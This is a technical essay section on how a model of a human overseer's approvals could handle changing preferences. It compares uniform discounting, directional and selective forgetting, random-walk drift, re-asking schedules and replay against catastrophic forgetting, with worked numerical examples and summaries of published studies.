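
### Why these tests favour discounting

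In these tests, the old labels were often wrong and there were plenty of new ones. When the two reward models disagreed on every training pair, every label from before the switch was misleading, so there were no valid judgments to lose. For the survey data, Son and colleagues kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 0.2 in probability. All the test items followed the new preferences, and Son and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for cases where the old and new preferences agreed. The results therefore provide much evidence about update accuracy but little about retention accuracy.

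The tests also couldn't show what happens to rarely asked judgments. In the two sets labelled by reward models, each prompt received a random time step, so every kind of prompt kept appearing among the newest labels. The theory doesn't address rarely asked judgments either. It assumes a minimum number of labels at every step, a mix of prompts that doesn't change over time, and data that cover every direction in which cases can differ. A log whose only labels on deletions are 50 weeks old violates the assumption of an unchanging mix. Without the assumption about labels at every step, a factor in the bound can be as large as γ^(−(T − 1)), which is about 169 for γ = 0.95 and T = 101. The factor is under a square root, so the bound can grow about thirteenfold.

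How much the choice of γ matters probably also depends on the amount of data. With 20 labels per step, even γ = 0.5 leaves an effective sample size of 60. The tests with reward models had 100 or 150 labels per step, and 100 per step leaves about 3,900 at γ = 0.95. If an overseer gave one label per step, the effective sample size would be 3 at γ = 0.5 and 39 at γ = 0.95.

In the helpfulness and safety tests with a sudden change, Son and colleagues also used the date of the change to set γ. Their formula was γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp), where t_cp is the step at which the preferences switch. For a switch at step 81, γ is about 0.76, which gives labels from before the switch less than 1% of the weight of the newest. A system that knew the date so exactly could just delete the contradicted labels. The tests on survey questions and on general prompts used a fixed γ of 0.95, so their gains don't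 depend on knowing the date. In the helpfulness and safety test with a gradual change, performance depended on the γ chosen, although NS-DPO still beat ordinary DPO.

When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026, *PEARL*) simulated changes in only some preferences, sliding windows and discounting scored 3 to 10 points below a method that forgets selectively.

### Netflix ratings and the case against decay

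The best-known evidence against discounting older labels comes from *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009). Koren used more than 100 million dated film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave over six years, and tested his models on ratings each customer gave after those in the training data.

Koren tried several rates of exponential decay on two kinds of recommender. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker and were best with no decay. He gives no figures for these trials but describes the result as consistent. Customers' tastes did change over the years, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped to show which films appeal to the same people. With little data per customer, down-weighting old ratings discarded more useful information than noise.

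Koren's alternative was to fit all the ratings equally and let parts of the model change with time. His simplest model predicts customer u's rating of film i on day t as

μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t),

where μ is the overall average, b_u(t) is how generous the customer is on that day, and b_i(t) is how well liked the film is at that time. The film's term has a permanent part plus an adjustment for each period of about ten weeks. The customer's term has three parts, namely a permanent level, a gradual trend and an adjustment for that single day.

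He measured error in stars, as the square root of the average squared error. With no time effects, the error was 0.9799. Accounting for changes in the films' popularity reduced it to 0.9771, and accounting for customers' gradual trends reduced it to 0.9731. Adjusting for single days reduced it much further, to 0.9605. A customer's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or someone else in the household using the account.

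His full model also represents each film and customer by a list of numbers, and predicts a higher rating when the two lists match well. Only the customer's numbers change over time. The model's error was 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for a similar model without time effects. Accounting for time helped more than enlarging the model, since a version with time effects and ten numbers per customer was more accurate than one with 200 numbers and no time effects.

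Koren used exponential decay only in his second recommender. It predicts a customer's rating of a film from their ratings of related films, and gives each of those ratings less weight the further it is in time from the one being predicted. The model learns a separate decay rate for each customer. However, every past rating counts equally in the training loss. If a customer gave two films similar ratings in the same week five years ago, that is still good evidence that the films are related, even if the customer's taste has since changed.

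A similar overseer model could use the score

s(x, a, t) = b(t) + w·φ(x, a),

where b(t) is how lenient the overseer is about drafts at time t, and the feature weights w stay fixed. When the overseer starts approving more drafts, b(t) rises. The 200 older labels can still show, for example, that they are more cautious about clients than about consultants. Discounting would throw that information away along with the stale level of leniency. The fixed weights are an assumption, though, and if the overseer's attitude to clients is what changed, equal weighting will keep the old attitude in the model. A separate adjustment for each day or session could keep the model from mistaking one bad mood for a change of view.

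Part of Koren's result doesn't apply to a single overseer. Old Netflix ratings were valuable partly because they revealed patterns across half a million people, and one person's log has no such patterns. His error measure is also an average over all ratings, so it doesn't show whether discounting old ratings would have helped with the customers whose tastes changed most. Still, his finding is a good reason not to assume that discounting is harmless because it was harmless in the NS-DPO tests. Those tests had enough recent labels to replace the old ones, which may not be true of an overseer's log.

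### Learning the discount from data

A single γ can't suit both stable periods and periods of rapid change, so recent work tries to avoid fixing it in advance. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms for discounted losses needed to know the factor, although the right one may vary over time and between tasks. It looks for an algorithm with guarantees that hold simultaneously across a range of factors. With such guarantees, not knowing γ at the start would no longer be a disadvantage, but someone would still have to decide which γ describes what matters about the overseer.

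*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) adjusts the factor after every observation. It measures how far the new observation departs from the past data and uses an approximate gradient of that discrepancy to move the factor. A learning rate controls the size of each move, and a limit keeps the factor between 0 and 1 even after an odd observation. For an overseer model, this would allow quick forgetting during a change and long memory afterwards. But choosing the learning rate means deciding how much evidence to require, and with few, noisy labels that may be no easier than choosing γ.

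*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) estimates the latest value in a sequence by wavelet denoising, without a discount or a window. This technique rewrites the sequence as an average plus differences at several time scales, then removes differences small enough to be noise, which smooths out brief wobbles but keeps large, lasting shifts. The paper proves error bounds that hold without knowing in advance how much the data drift.

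Forgetting can also happen in the model's weights instead of the labels. *Learning to Forget* (2026) adapts the rate of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero unless new data keep them up. In one test, a network learned to imitate a second network whose final layer changed periodically. Adaptive decay reduced the error and made the starting rate matter less, although a well-tuned fixed rate on the final layer also did reasonably well. The learner received a new example at every step, so it never had to preserve anything that the data had stopped covering.

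The best amount of past data to use varies a lot between problems. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), the best window for comparing models was large for stable data, medium for data on research papers and small for house prices in Dubai. The paper's method used the data to choose a window, which did about as well as the best one in hindsight. A designer can choose γ similarly, with a backtest that checks how well the model would have predicted later labels under each candidate value.

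All of these methods can use different speeds for different kinds of case, but only *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) builds the difference into the weights themselves. Because some topics on social media last while others soon pass, it uses a small network to mix several decay rates for each example. Suppose the rates are 0.95 and 0.999 per week. If the weight for drafts is nine parts fast decay to one part slow, a draft label keeps about 16% of its weight after 50 weeks. If the proportions are reversed for deletions, a deletion label keeps about 86%.

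To learn those proportions, the network needs examples of how well old labels predict new ones of the same kind. The log has 80 recent labels on drafts and none on deletions. The network would have to estimate the proportion for deletions from their similarity to other cases, and if the estimate were wrong, no new label would correct it.

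## Forgetting only where new labels contradict old ones

Uniform discounting reduces the weight of old judgments even when the overseer has never reversed them. The 20 refusals to delete records in the 1,000-label log are about 50 weeks old. With γ = 0.95 per week, each keeps 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its weight. Together they count as about 1.5 labels, although no later answer contradicts them.

Reducing the weight of old labels doesn't always change the prediction. If deletions have their own score and nothing else affects it, 20 equally faded refusals still give an approval rate of zero. But most models also include a prior, a starting assumption that prevents extreme predictions from little data. Suppose the prior counts as one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal. At full weight, the 20 refusals give a predicted approval rate of 1/22, or about 5%. At a total weight of 1.5, they give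 1/3.5, or about 29%. Features shared by deletions and drafts can also distort the prediction, because recent labels on drafts outweigh the faded refusals wherever the model can't fit both.

### A separate clock for each topic

The simplest remedy is to reduce a label's weight only when newer labels on the same topic arrive. The last 80 labels on drafts then reduce the older ones to 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%, of their weight. The refusals on deletions keep their full weight because no newer label concerns deletions.

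How well this works depends on how the topics are divided. If "drafts" covers both clients and consultants, a run of answers about consultants will gradually displace the overseer's earlier answers about clients. Narrower topics avoid that, but each has fewer labels. Some cases also belong to two topics, such as a request to send a draft to a client and then delete the local copy.

Discounting old labels separately for each feature, instead of each topic, avoids having to sort cases into topics. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) describes a method of this kind, called multiple forgetting, which gives each of two parameters its own discount factor. Setting a parameter's factor to 1 whenever a label doesn't involve it would prevent that label from causing any forgetting for that parameter. But different kinds of cases can share a feature. If drafts and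 deletions are both "hard to undo", every label on a draft also discounts what the model learned about that feature from deletions.

### How certainty drains away

Engineers have studied this problem in recursive least squares, a method that updates a weighted-sum model after each new label without refitting it to the whole log. It minimizes squared errors, so it is only an approximation for yes-or-no answers, but its updates are exact and easy to follow.

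The model predicts w·φ, where φ lists the features of a case and w holds the weights. It also keeps an information matrix R, which records how much evidence the labels have given about each combination of features. With a discount factor γ, a new label y changes both:

R_new = γR + φφᵀ

w_new = w + R_new⁻¹φ(y − w·φ).

The first line discounts all the old evidence and adds the evidence from the new label. The second moves the weights towards the new answer, and further where there is less evidence. The uncertainty of a prediction is φᵀR⁻¹φ times the noise variance in one label.

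While no label arrives for some combination of features, each step multiplies its evidence by γ and its uncertainty by 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, uncertainty grows thirteenfold in 50 steps. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) works through the case of a single parameter that stops receiving data. The estimate doesn't change, but its uncertainty grows without limit, so the next label can overturn the prediction even if that label is noisy.

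Engineers avoid this by requiring persistent excitation, which means that every stretch of data of some fixed length must cover every combination of features. An overseer's log isn't guaranteed to meet that requirement. Accuracy on recent data won't reveal the problem. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, the errors on arriving data shrink to zero whether or not the data cover every combination.

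In one of their examples, the true weights are 0.4 and 1.4, but the two features always appear together in equal amounts. The method starts both weights at zero and can learn only that they add up to 1.8, so it settles on 0.9 for each. Its predictions are right for every case it receives but would be wrong for any case with only one of the features.

### Directional forgetting

Lai and Bernstein write many forgetting methods in one form,

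R_new = R − F + φφᵀ,

where F is the evidence that the method removes. Ordinary recursive least squares sets F to zero, and uniform discounting sets it to (1 − γ)R, which takes a share of everything. In 1984, Kulhavý and Kárný proposed removing evidence only along the features of the case that had just arrived. As Lai and Bernstein restate it, the update is

R_new = R + βφφᵀ, with β = γ − (1 − γ)/u,

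where u is the uncertainty about the new case before its label arrives. When u is large, β is close to γ, so the label adds nearly its full evidence. When u is small, β can be negative, because the method then removes more old evidence about that kind of case than the label adds.

Here is an example with two overlapping features, "leaves the company" and "hard to undo". A draft has both, so its features are (1, 1). A deletion has only the second, so its features are (0, 1). After 20 labels on each,

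R = 20 × (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + 20 × (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ.

Now 50 more labels arrive, all on drafts, and γ is 0.95. For the first label, u is 1/20, so β is 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, and the evidence on drafts falls from 20 to 19.95.

| | At the start | After 50 draft labels, uniform | After 50 draft labels, directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on drafts | 20 | 20 | 19.1 |
| Evidence on deletions | 20 | 1.5 | 20 |
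| How far one new deletion label moves the deletion prediction | 5% | 41% | 5% |

If the overseer then approves a deletion by mistake, uniform discounting raises the predicted approval of deletions from 0% to 41%, while directional forgetting raises it to about 5%. Directional forgetting protects the evidence on deletions even though drafts and deletions share a feature. Discounting the two features on separate schedules would not protect that evidence.

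Directional forgetting discounts old evidence whenever a similar case arrives, even if the new label agrees with the old ones. This does little harm when the cases are identical, because the new label replaces the evidence that was discounted. But real cases are rarely identical, and a year of varied drafts may lead the method to discount evidence about most combinations of features in a small model. The method also can't update what was learned about kinds of cases that no longer arrive. Lai and Bernstein's proof that the estimates converge to the truth still assumes persistent excitation, meaning that new cases keep providing information about every combination of features.

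### How PEARL responds to surprising errors

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's method, PEARL, forgets only after a surprising error. They built it for a system that chooses one of several responses for a user and then receives the user's rating of only that response. A small neural network turns each user-response pair into a list g of 128 numbers and uses it to predict a rating between 0 and 1. A matrix A plays the same role as R. It starts as the identity matrix, and the uncertainty of a prediction is √(gᵀA⁻¹g).

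PEARL also keeps an error tracker ε for each user, which starts at 0.5. Each interaction then goes as follows:

1. PEARL adds a bonus of 4 × ε × uncertainty to each predicted rating and picks the response with the highest total.
2. When the rating arrives, PEARL adds ggᵀ to A, which makes it more certain about similar cases.
3. If the size of the error, |e|, is larger than ε, and ε is above 0.05, PEARL adds 0.01 × e² × ggᵀ to A⁻¹. This restores some uncertainty along g.
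4. PEARL caps the uncertainty in every direction at its starting value, so it never becomes less certain than it was before it saw any data.
5. PEARL updates the tracker to 0.3ε + 0.7|e|.

Suppose ε is 0.1, g has length 1, and the evidence along g is 100. PEARL predicts a rating of 0.8, but the user gives 0.2, so the error is 0.6. The new rating raises the evidence to 101, and restoring uncertainty then lowers it to about 74. The tracker jumps to 0.45, so next time the bonus for trying uncertain responses is more than four times as large. Directions at right angles to g keep all their evidence.

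PEARL makes the model less certain about cases whose features overlap with g, because it adds uncertainty directly along g. Kulhavý and Kárný's method instead changes the evidence along φ. In the earlier two-feature example, a surprise on a draft would raise the squared uncertainty about deletions under PEARL by a quarter as much as it does for drafts. Under Kulhavý and Kárný's update, the uncertainty about deletions would not rise.

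In an overseer model, restored uncertainty could prompt the system to refer more cases of that kind to the overseer, but yes-or-no answers would cause trouble. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of approval, and the overseer's answers are 10% noise. The error is 0.1 nine times in ten, so the tracker settles near 0.1. An occasional mistaken approval gives an error of 0.9 and restores uncertainty, even though the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule found that a single contradiction at this noise level means only a 32% chance that the overseer's view has changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave adapting the method to yes-or-no feedback for future work. Even with ratings, the update fired on about 40% of interactions, so an error did not have to be very unusual to count as surprising.

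### How much uniform forgetting wastes

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also give a theoretical argument for selective forgetting. Suppose the model has d directions and the user's preferences have changed in s of them. Uniform discounting has to raise uncertainty in all d directions to raise it in those s. If uncertainty starts out equal in every direction, the total increase is d/s times the increase in the changed directions. With d = 128 and s = 5, which they consider typical of their data, this ratio is about 25. If uncertainty is restored only in the changed directions, the ratio is 1.

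An overseer's log doesn't meet the condition of equal uncertainty, because some matters have many more labels than others. Without that condition, the proof guarantees only d/(sκ), where κ is the largest uncertainty divided by the smallest.

If purchases, drafts and deletions in the 1,000-label log are treated as three separate directions, their uncertainties are 1/700, 1/280 and 1/20, which add up to 0.055. If the overseer changes their mind only about drafts, the d/s rule gives a ratio of 3. The actual ratio is 0.055 divided by 1/280, or about 15, because uniform discounting adds most of its uncertainty where there was least evidence. If the change concerns only deletions, the ratio is 1.1, so uniform discounting adds almost no unnecessary uncertainty. The d/s rule understates the case for selective forgetting when the overseer changes their mind about something they often decide, and overstates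 it for judgments they are rarely asked to make.

### What PEARL achieved on real ratings

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept the 5,011 interactions that had four responses with clearly different ratings. They trained the network on half of each person's data, then inverted the ratings of half the people, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The scores below are average ratings, from 0 to 1, of the responses each method chose over ten passes through the remaining data.

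| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Greedy selection (always the highest prediction) | 0.601 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window (1,000 interactions) | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

When preferences were stable, with no inversion, PEARL scored 0.681, only slightly below greedy selection's 0.684. Restoring uncertainty after every interaction, surprising or not, scored 0.637. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from restoring uncertainty in particular directions, and little from doing so only after a surprise.

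The gains also depended on conditions that an overseer model may not meet. The ten passes replayed the same interactions, whereas an overseer normally answers each question once. After one pass, PEARL had no significant lead over greedy selection at this level of inversion, and greedy selection was ahead when only a quarter of the people changed. In a separate test where preferences changed over three passes and then settled, restored uncertainty added only 0.002.

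More importantly, the PRISM test reversed either all of a person's ratings or none of them, whereas Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate PEARL with someone who changes their mind about verbosity but not about formality. The results show how well PEARL adapts when some users change and others don't, but not that it can separate one person's stale judgments from those that still hold.

Even across people, the evidence on retention is mixed. The paper describes the methods as performing similarly for people whose ratings stayed the same, but it reports that the average shortfall from the best available response in this group was 0.240 under PEARL and 0.190 under greedy selection. For people whose ratings had flipped, PEARL did better, with a shortfall of 0.227 compared with 0.355 under greedy selection.

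PEARL also applies selective forgetting only to its uncertainty. The predictions come from the network, which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy periodically retrained on at most the latest 2,000 observations, regardless of what they covered. They then rebuilt the uncertainty matrix from the network's new features. So PEARL's uncertainty about a judgment could stay low between retrainings, and the network could still lose that judgment at the next one.

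### Silence doesn't prove that a view is stable

Topic clocks and directional forgetting both keep a judgment at full weight as long as no similar case comes up. A refusal from ten years ago would then count as much as one from yesterday, even though the overseer may have changed their mind since.

A random-walk model allows for this. It assumes that the overseer's view moves a little each month, in a direction that nobody can predict. Since the view is as likely to have moved one way as the other, the best prediction stays where it was and only its variance grows. The Kalman filter is the standard way to update such a model. If the estimate m had variance C after the last label, the drift adds variance q per month, and t months have passed, then

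V = C + qt

K = V/(V + v)

m_new = m + K(y − m), with new variance (1 − K)V.

Here v is the variance of the noise in one label, and the estimate moves a fraction K of the way toward each new label.

If C = 0.04, q = 0.01 and v = 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no answer can have, a label that arrives now moves the estimate 0.04/0.29, or 14%, of the way toward the label's value. After a year without labels, V is 0.16 and a new label moves the estimate 0.16/0.41, or 39%, of the way. If the model predicted a 10% chance of approval and the overseer approves, the prediction rises to 22% in the first case and 45% in the second.

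The random walk adds a fixed amount to the variance each month, whereas uniform discounting multiplies it. At γ = 0.95 per week, discounting raises a variance of 0.04 to 0.52 after 50 weeks and 6.8 after 100, but an approval rate between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The random walk gives 0.16 after one year and 0.28 after two, which is slightly over that limit, so it also needs a cap like PEARL's.

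A more careful version lets the score drift instead of the approval rate and converts the score to a probability. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, a score with mean m and variance V gives

P(approve) = Φ(m/√(1 + V)).

A score of 2 with no uncertainty means a 97.7% chance of approval. If silence raises the score's variance to 1, the chance falls to 92%, and a system that acts only above 95% has to ask again. A score of −2 starts at a 2.3% chance and rises to 8% with the same variance. The probability never crosses 50%, however long the silence lasts. So after a long silence, the system may have to ask again about something the person once approved, but it won't treat a refusal as permission, provided it never acts on a probability below 50%.

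The random walk can also allow for views that change together. For example, a data breach might make the overseer more cautious about both drafts and deletions. If the two views drift with a correlation of 0.5 and each gains a variance of 0.12 over a year, their covariance grows by 0.06. A new draft label that moves the draft estimate 39% of the way to the answer then also moves the deletion estimate by 0.06/0.41, or 15%, of the gap between the old draft estimate and the answer. Changing the deletion estimate this way departs from the rule of forgetting only where labels contradict each other, and it damages a still-valid judgment if the assumed correlation is wrong. It is safer to use the correlation to choose the next question, so that a reversal on drafts prompts a question about deletions.

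### A schedule for asking again

The system uses the growing variance to decide when to ask the overseer about old cases again. Suppose the designer sets a maximum variance of 0.10. If the variance starts at 0.04 and grows by 0.01 a month, it reaches that limit after six months.

The number of labels needed to restore it follows from adding precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. At the limit the precision is 10, the target is 1/0.04 = 25, and each label adds 1/0.25 = 4. In general, the number needed is

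n = v(1/C − 1/V).

Here that is 0.25 × (25 − 10) = 3.75, or about four labels. A kind of case that never comes up by itself therefore needs about eight questions a year. If the designer waited a full year instead, the variance would reach 0.16 and about five questions would bring it back down. That saves three questions a year, but the system relies on less certain predictions for longer.

Spreading the questions out works better than asking them in batches. One question every month and a half still comes to eight a year, and in the long run it keeps the variance between about 0.054 and 0.069. It also avoids getting four answers that all reflect the same mood. If an answer contradicts the old view, the system should ask the next questions sooner.

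The system can ask the overseer about old cases from the log again, since it stored them as the overseer saw them. If the answer changes, the request itself can't be the reason, though circumstances may have changed. When the action would do lasting damage, the system should ask about it hypothetically. It should also leave out the earlier answer so that the overseer doesn't repeat it just to be consistent. Asking eight questions a year about each of 20 rarely asked kinds of case would take 160 questions, or about three a week. If that is too many, the system should start with old permissions for harmful actions, because an outdated refusal usually does less damage than an outdated approval.

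The schedule depends on the drift rate q, which is hard to measure. If one person answers similar questions t months apart, the expected squared difference between the answers is 2v + qt. With the numbers above, that is 0.50 for answers given on the same day and 0.62 for answers given a year apart. Yes-or-no answers vary so much that telling these figures apart reliably would take more than 130 pairs of answers at each interval, far more than most overseers will supply on a rarely asked matter. A designer will usually have to choose a value for q and check how much the predictions depend on it.

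### Tracking individual Supreme Court justices

Political scientists have used a random walk to follow individual judges over decades. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, analysed the votes of 29 US Supreme Court justices in 3,450 non-unanimous cases between 1953 and 1999. Each justice j has a position θ on a single scale from liberal to conservative in each yearly term t, and this position follows its own random walk from term to term. The probability that the justice votes to reverse the lower court in case k is

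Φ(α_k + β_k θ_tj),

where α_k and β_k describe the case. Martin and Quinn estimated the positions and the case numbers together.

Martin and Quinn found that many justices moved. Harry Blackmun started well to the right of centre and retired as one of the most liberal justices. They estimated the probability that he was further right in 1980 than in his first term at 0.00. For Potter Stewart, the probability that he was further right in 1979 than in 1958 was 0.14, which they did not count as significant. John Harlan was almost certainly further right in 1964 than in 1954. By 1970, the probability that he was further right than in 1954 had fallen to 0.55, so he had probably moved back, which a method that looked only for a single permanent change would have missed.

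Martin and Quinn chose the drift variance themselves, setting it at 0.1 per term for every justice except William Douglas. They gave him 0.001 because he held extreme positions and heard few cases late in his career. Several justices still showed clear trends when the variance was lowered to 0.01, but near 0.001 the positions became fairly flat. An overseer model could use the same check. If a change appears only under a high drift rate, the system should ask the person again before acting on it.

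Letting the justices' positions change over time improved the fit only slightly. The model classified 76% of votes correctly, compared with 74% when positions were fixed and 63% for always guessing reversal. Martin and Quinn had fitted the model to these same votes, so the figures don't show how well it would predict new ones. They also estimated each position partly from later votes, which an overseer model doesn't have when predicting. Still, the random walk nearly always gave more precise positions than estimating each term separately, because it also used evidence from neighbouring terms. A public dataset, Martin-Quinn Scores, now covers the terms from October 1937 to October 2021.

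Up to nine justices vote on each of the Court's cases, so if one justice's votes change while the others' don't, a change in the cases is a less likely explanation. With only one overseer, there are no other votes to compare, and a run of refusals could mean stricter standards or worse proposals. Asking the overseer about an old proposal again partly solves this, because the proposal stays the same.

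The justices also voted on about 70 of these cases a term on average, so their positions never went long without new evidence. Because each justice had only one position per term, a shift driven by civil rights cases also changed the model's predictions for economic cases. An overseer model would need one random walk for drafts and another for deletions. The log has only 20 deletion labels, all from about the same time, so it can't show how fast the overseer's view of deletions drifts. The designer would have to set that rate by hand, as Martin and Quinn did for Douglas.

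## Retraining the network on new labels and replaying old ones

Selective forgetting protects the evidence behind an old judgment. But a neural network usually makes the prediction, and further training can change that prediction even when the evidence stays the same.

### How new training erases an old judgment

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose each case has two features, "affects company data" and "sends it to someone". Deleting a record has the features (1, 0), and sharing a draft has (1, 1). The score is the weighted sum of the features, and the training targets are −1 for a refusal and +1 for an approval. Weights of (−1, 0) give both actions a score of −1, so the model predicts a refusal for both, which matches the overseer's earlier judgments.

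The overseer then starts approving sharing, and the developer trains the model only on the new labels. Each step changes the weights by η × error × features, where η is the step size. Sharing has a 1 in both places, so every step raises both weights equally. With η = 0.25:

| Training | Weights | Score for sharing | Score for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| After one step | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |
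| After two steps | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| At the end | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The model now approves sharing but no longer refuses deletion, although none of the new labels concerned deletion. If the developer replays one old deletion label alongside the new ones, the error on that label lowers only the first weight, and training ends at (−1, 2). These weights give +1 for sharing and −1 for deletion, so the two judgments are compatible. Without the replay, the model lost the judgment on deletion because the new labels did not determine the deletion score.

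Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 under the name "catastrophic interference". *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as the origin and finds the same problem in current language models. The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on one task after another. By the end, its scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 12.6 to 27.4 points, depending on the set of tasks.

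Larger models also forget earlier tasks. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in sequence, using 5,000 examples per task. Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.1. One task was to classify statements on US monetary policy as dovish, hawkish or neutral. Qwen2.5-7B finished with 28% accuracy on this task, below the 33% expected from random guessing. When the researchers mixed 1% of each earlier task's examples into later training, its final accuracy was 70%.

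That 1% was only 50 examples per task, not many more than the 20 deletion labels in the 1,000-label log. But the model had already learned each task from 5,000 examples, so replaying 50 of them only had to preserve what it had learned. An overseer model has to learn about deletions from the same 20 labels that it later replays.

Chen and colleagues report that, with one of their methods, a third model, Qwen3-8B, scored exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on each of the eight tasks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce the same gap on every task, so the Qwen3-8B results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

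### Refitting on the whole log

The two-weight model forgets only because it is trained on the new labels after the old ones. If the developer starts again from the same base model and trains on all the labels together, there is no later stage in which new labels can overwrite old judgments.

Retraining usually takes little time for one overseer. A logistic model fits 1,000 labels almost instantly. Feng and colleagues report that language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters took 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per training pass with simple replay, on tasks of 1,000 examples. In their tests with the smallest model, training on all tasks together also gave better final scores than any sequential method. It averaged 77.4, 77.8 and 48.2 on three sets of tasks, compared with 72.9, 69.4 and 42.1 for the best sequential method. However, none of the old examples in these tests had become wrong, which favored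 using all of them.

A full refit prevents accidental forgetting, but what the model forgets still depends on how the designer weights the labels. Equal weights make the model blend the overseer's old and new views on drafts, while discounting all old labels at the same rate can make it forget that the overseer refuses deletions.

Starting from the base model also matters. If the developer starts from last month's model, its stale predictions carry over, and a short training run may not remove them.

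Refitting more often takes more computation. Suppose the overseer gives 20 labels a week. Over a year, refitting weekly on the growing log processes about 27,600 examples, counting one pass per refit. Refitting after every label processes about 541,000, while training once on each new label processes 1,040. If the network is large and each refit takes several passes, the developer may prefer small updates with replay, perhaps with a full refit at longer intervals.

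### What reward-model developers do with old labels

Developers of language models face the same choice when they collect human preferences in rounds. They train a reward model on the preferences, train the language model to score well on it, and then collect new preferences on the improved model's responses. This process is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting preferences in weekly batches as the model changed.

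Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways to combine the labels from different rounds. They ran four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions, and trained a new reward model from the same base every time. It learned from one of three sets:

- the newest round only
- a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round
- all the labels from every round.

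The researchers then trained a language model against each reward model and scored its responses with a much larger reward model, which had also supplied the labels. Training on all the labels consistently gave the best responses, as early as the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, did worse than training on all the labels when the models were small, but averaging the scores of larger models came close by the fourth round.

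For an overseer model, this supports keeping old labels that still hold. It doesn't show what to do with stale ones, because a single judge with unchanging standards supplied every label. The pooled set was also larger, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the additional data. They scored responses from the newest language model, so the results don't show how well each reward model still judged the kinds of responses that had stopped appearing.

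### Filling the replay buffer

When a full refit takes too much compute, the system replays labels from a buffer, a stored set of older labels. Reservoir sampling is a common way to maintain the buffer. The first B labels fill a buffer of size B. After that, the nth label enters with probability B/n and replaces a randomly chosen entry, so the buffer is always a random sample of all the labels so far.

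A random sample preserves the log's imbalance. From the 1,000-label log, a random buffer of 100 would keep about two of the 20 deletion labels, with a 12% chance of keeping none. If the log grows to 2,000 labels without another deletion, the expected number falls to one. A stratified buffer reserves space for each topic. The table compares the expected contents of a random buffer with those of a buffer that keeps all 20 deletions and splits the remaining space equally among the other topics.

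| Labels in a buffer of 100 | Random | Stratified by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 70 | 40 |
| Drafts, before the change | 20 | 29 |
| Drafts, after the change | 8 | 11 |
| Deletions | 2 | 20 |

The stratified buffer protects the refusals on deletions much better. It also contains a larger share of refusals than the log does, which may make the model too cautious about unfamiliar cases. The developer can correct for this by weighting the replayed labels, but that also weakens the protection. Some excess caution seems acceptable, since a needless question usually does less harm than a wrong deletion.

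Both Chen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues reserve buffer space for each earlier task. The tasks in their experiments all had about the same amount of data, so neither study tested stratifying on uneven amounts, where it is most useful. Those tasks also had known names, whereas an overseer model needs some way to assign cases to topics. If it files "archive and remove" under routine maintenance, the buffer may hold no deletions of that kind.

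Larger buffers help as long as their labels remain correct. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the average score rose from 42.5 with 2% of the old data (20 examples per task) to 43.9 with 10% and 46.4 with 50%. Storage isn't a problem with only one overseer, so the system can keep the whole log and limit only how many old labels it uses in each update.

### How much to replay

In the two-weight model, any amount of replay eventually leads to (−1, 2), because those weights fit both labels exactly, but less replay takes longer. Suppose η is 0.1 and the developer draws training examples at random. The deletion score rises towards zero while the model learns to approve sharing, then slowly returns to −1. After 200 examples, it averages about −0.1 if 1% of the examples are deletions and about −0.6 if 10% are. A developer who uses too little replay and stops once the new labels fit would release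 a model that barely refuses deletions.

More replay isn't always better. If an update has 100 batches of 32 labels, and four labels in each batch are for deletions, it uses each of the 20 deletion labels about 20 times. A large network may memorize those requests without learning what they have in common, and still approve a deletion that is worded differently. Varied cases help more than extra repetitions, which is another reason to ask the overseer about new cases of old kinds.

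### When to replay

FOREVER bases the timing of replay on a pattern in human memory, in which forgetting is fast soon after learning and slower later. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smallest model. While it trained on a new task, its error on earlier tasks grew by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps and by 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300.

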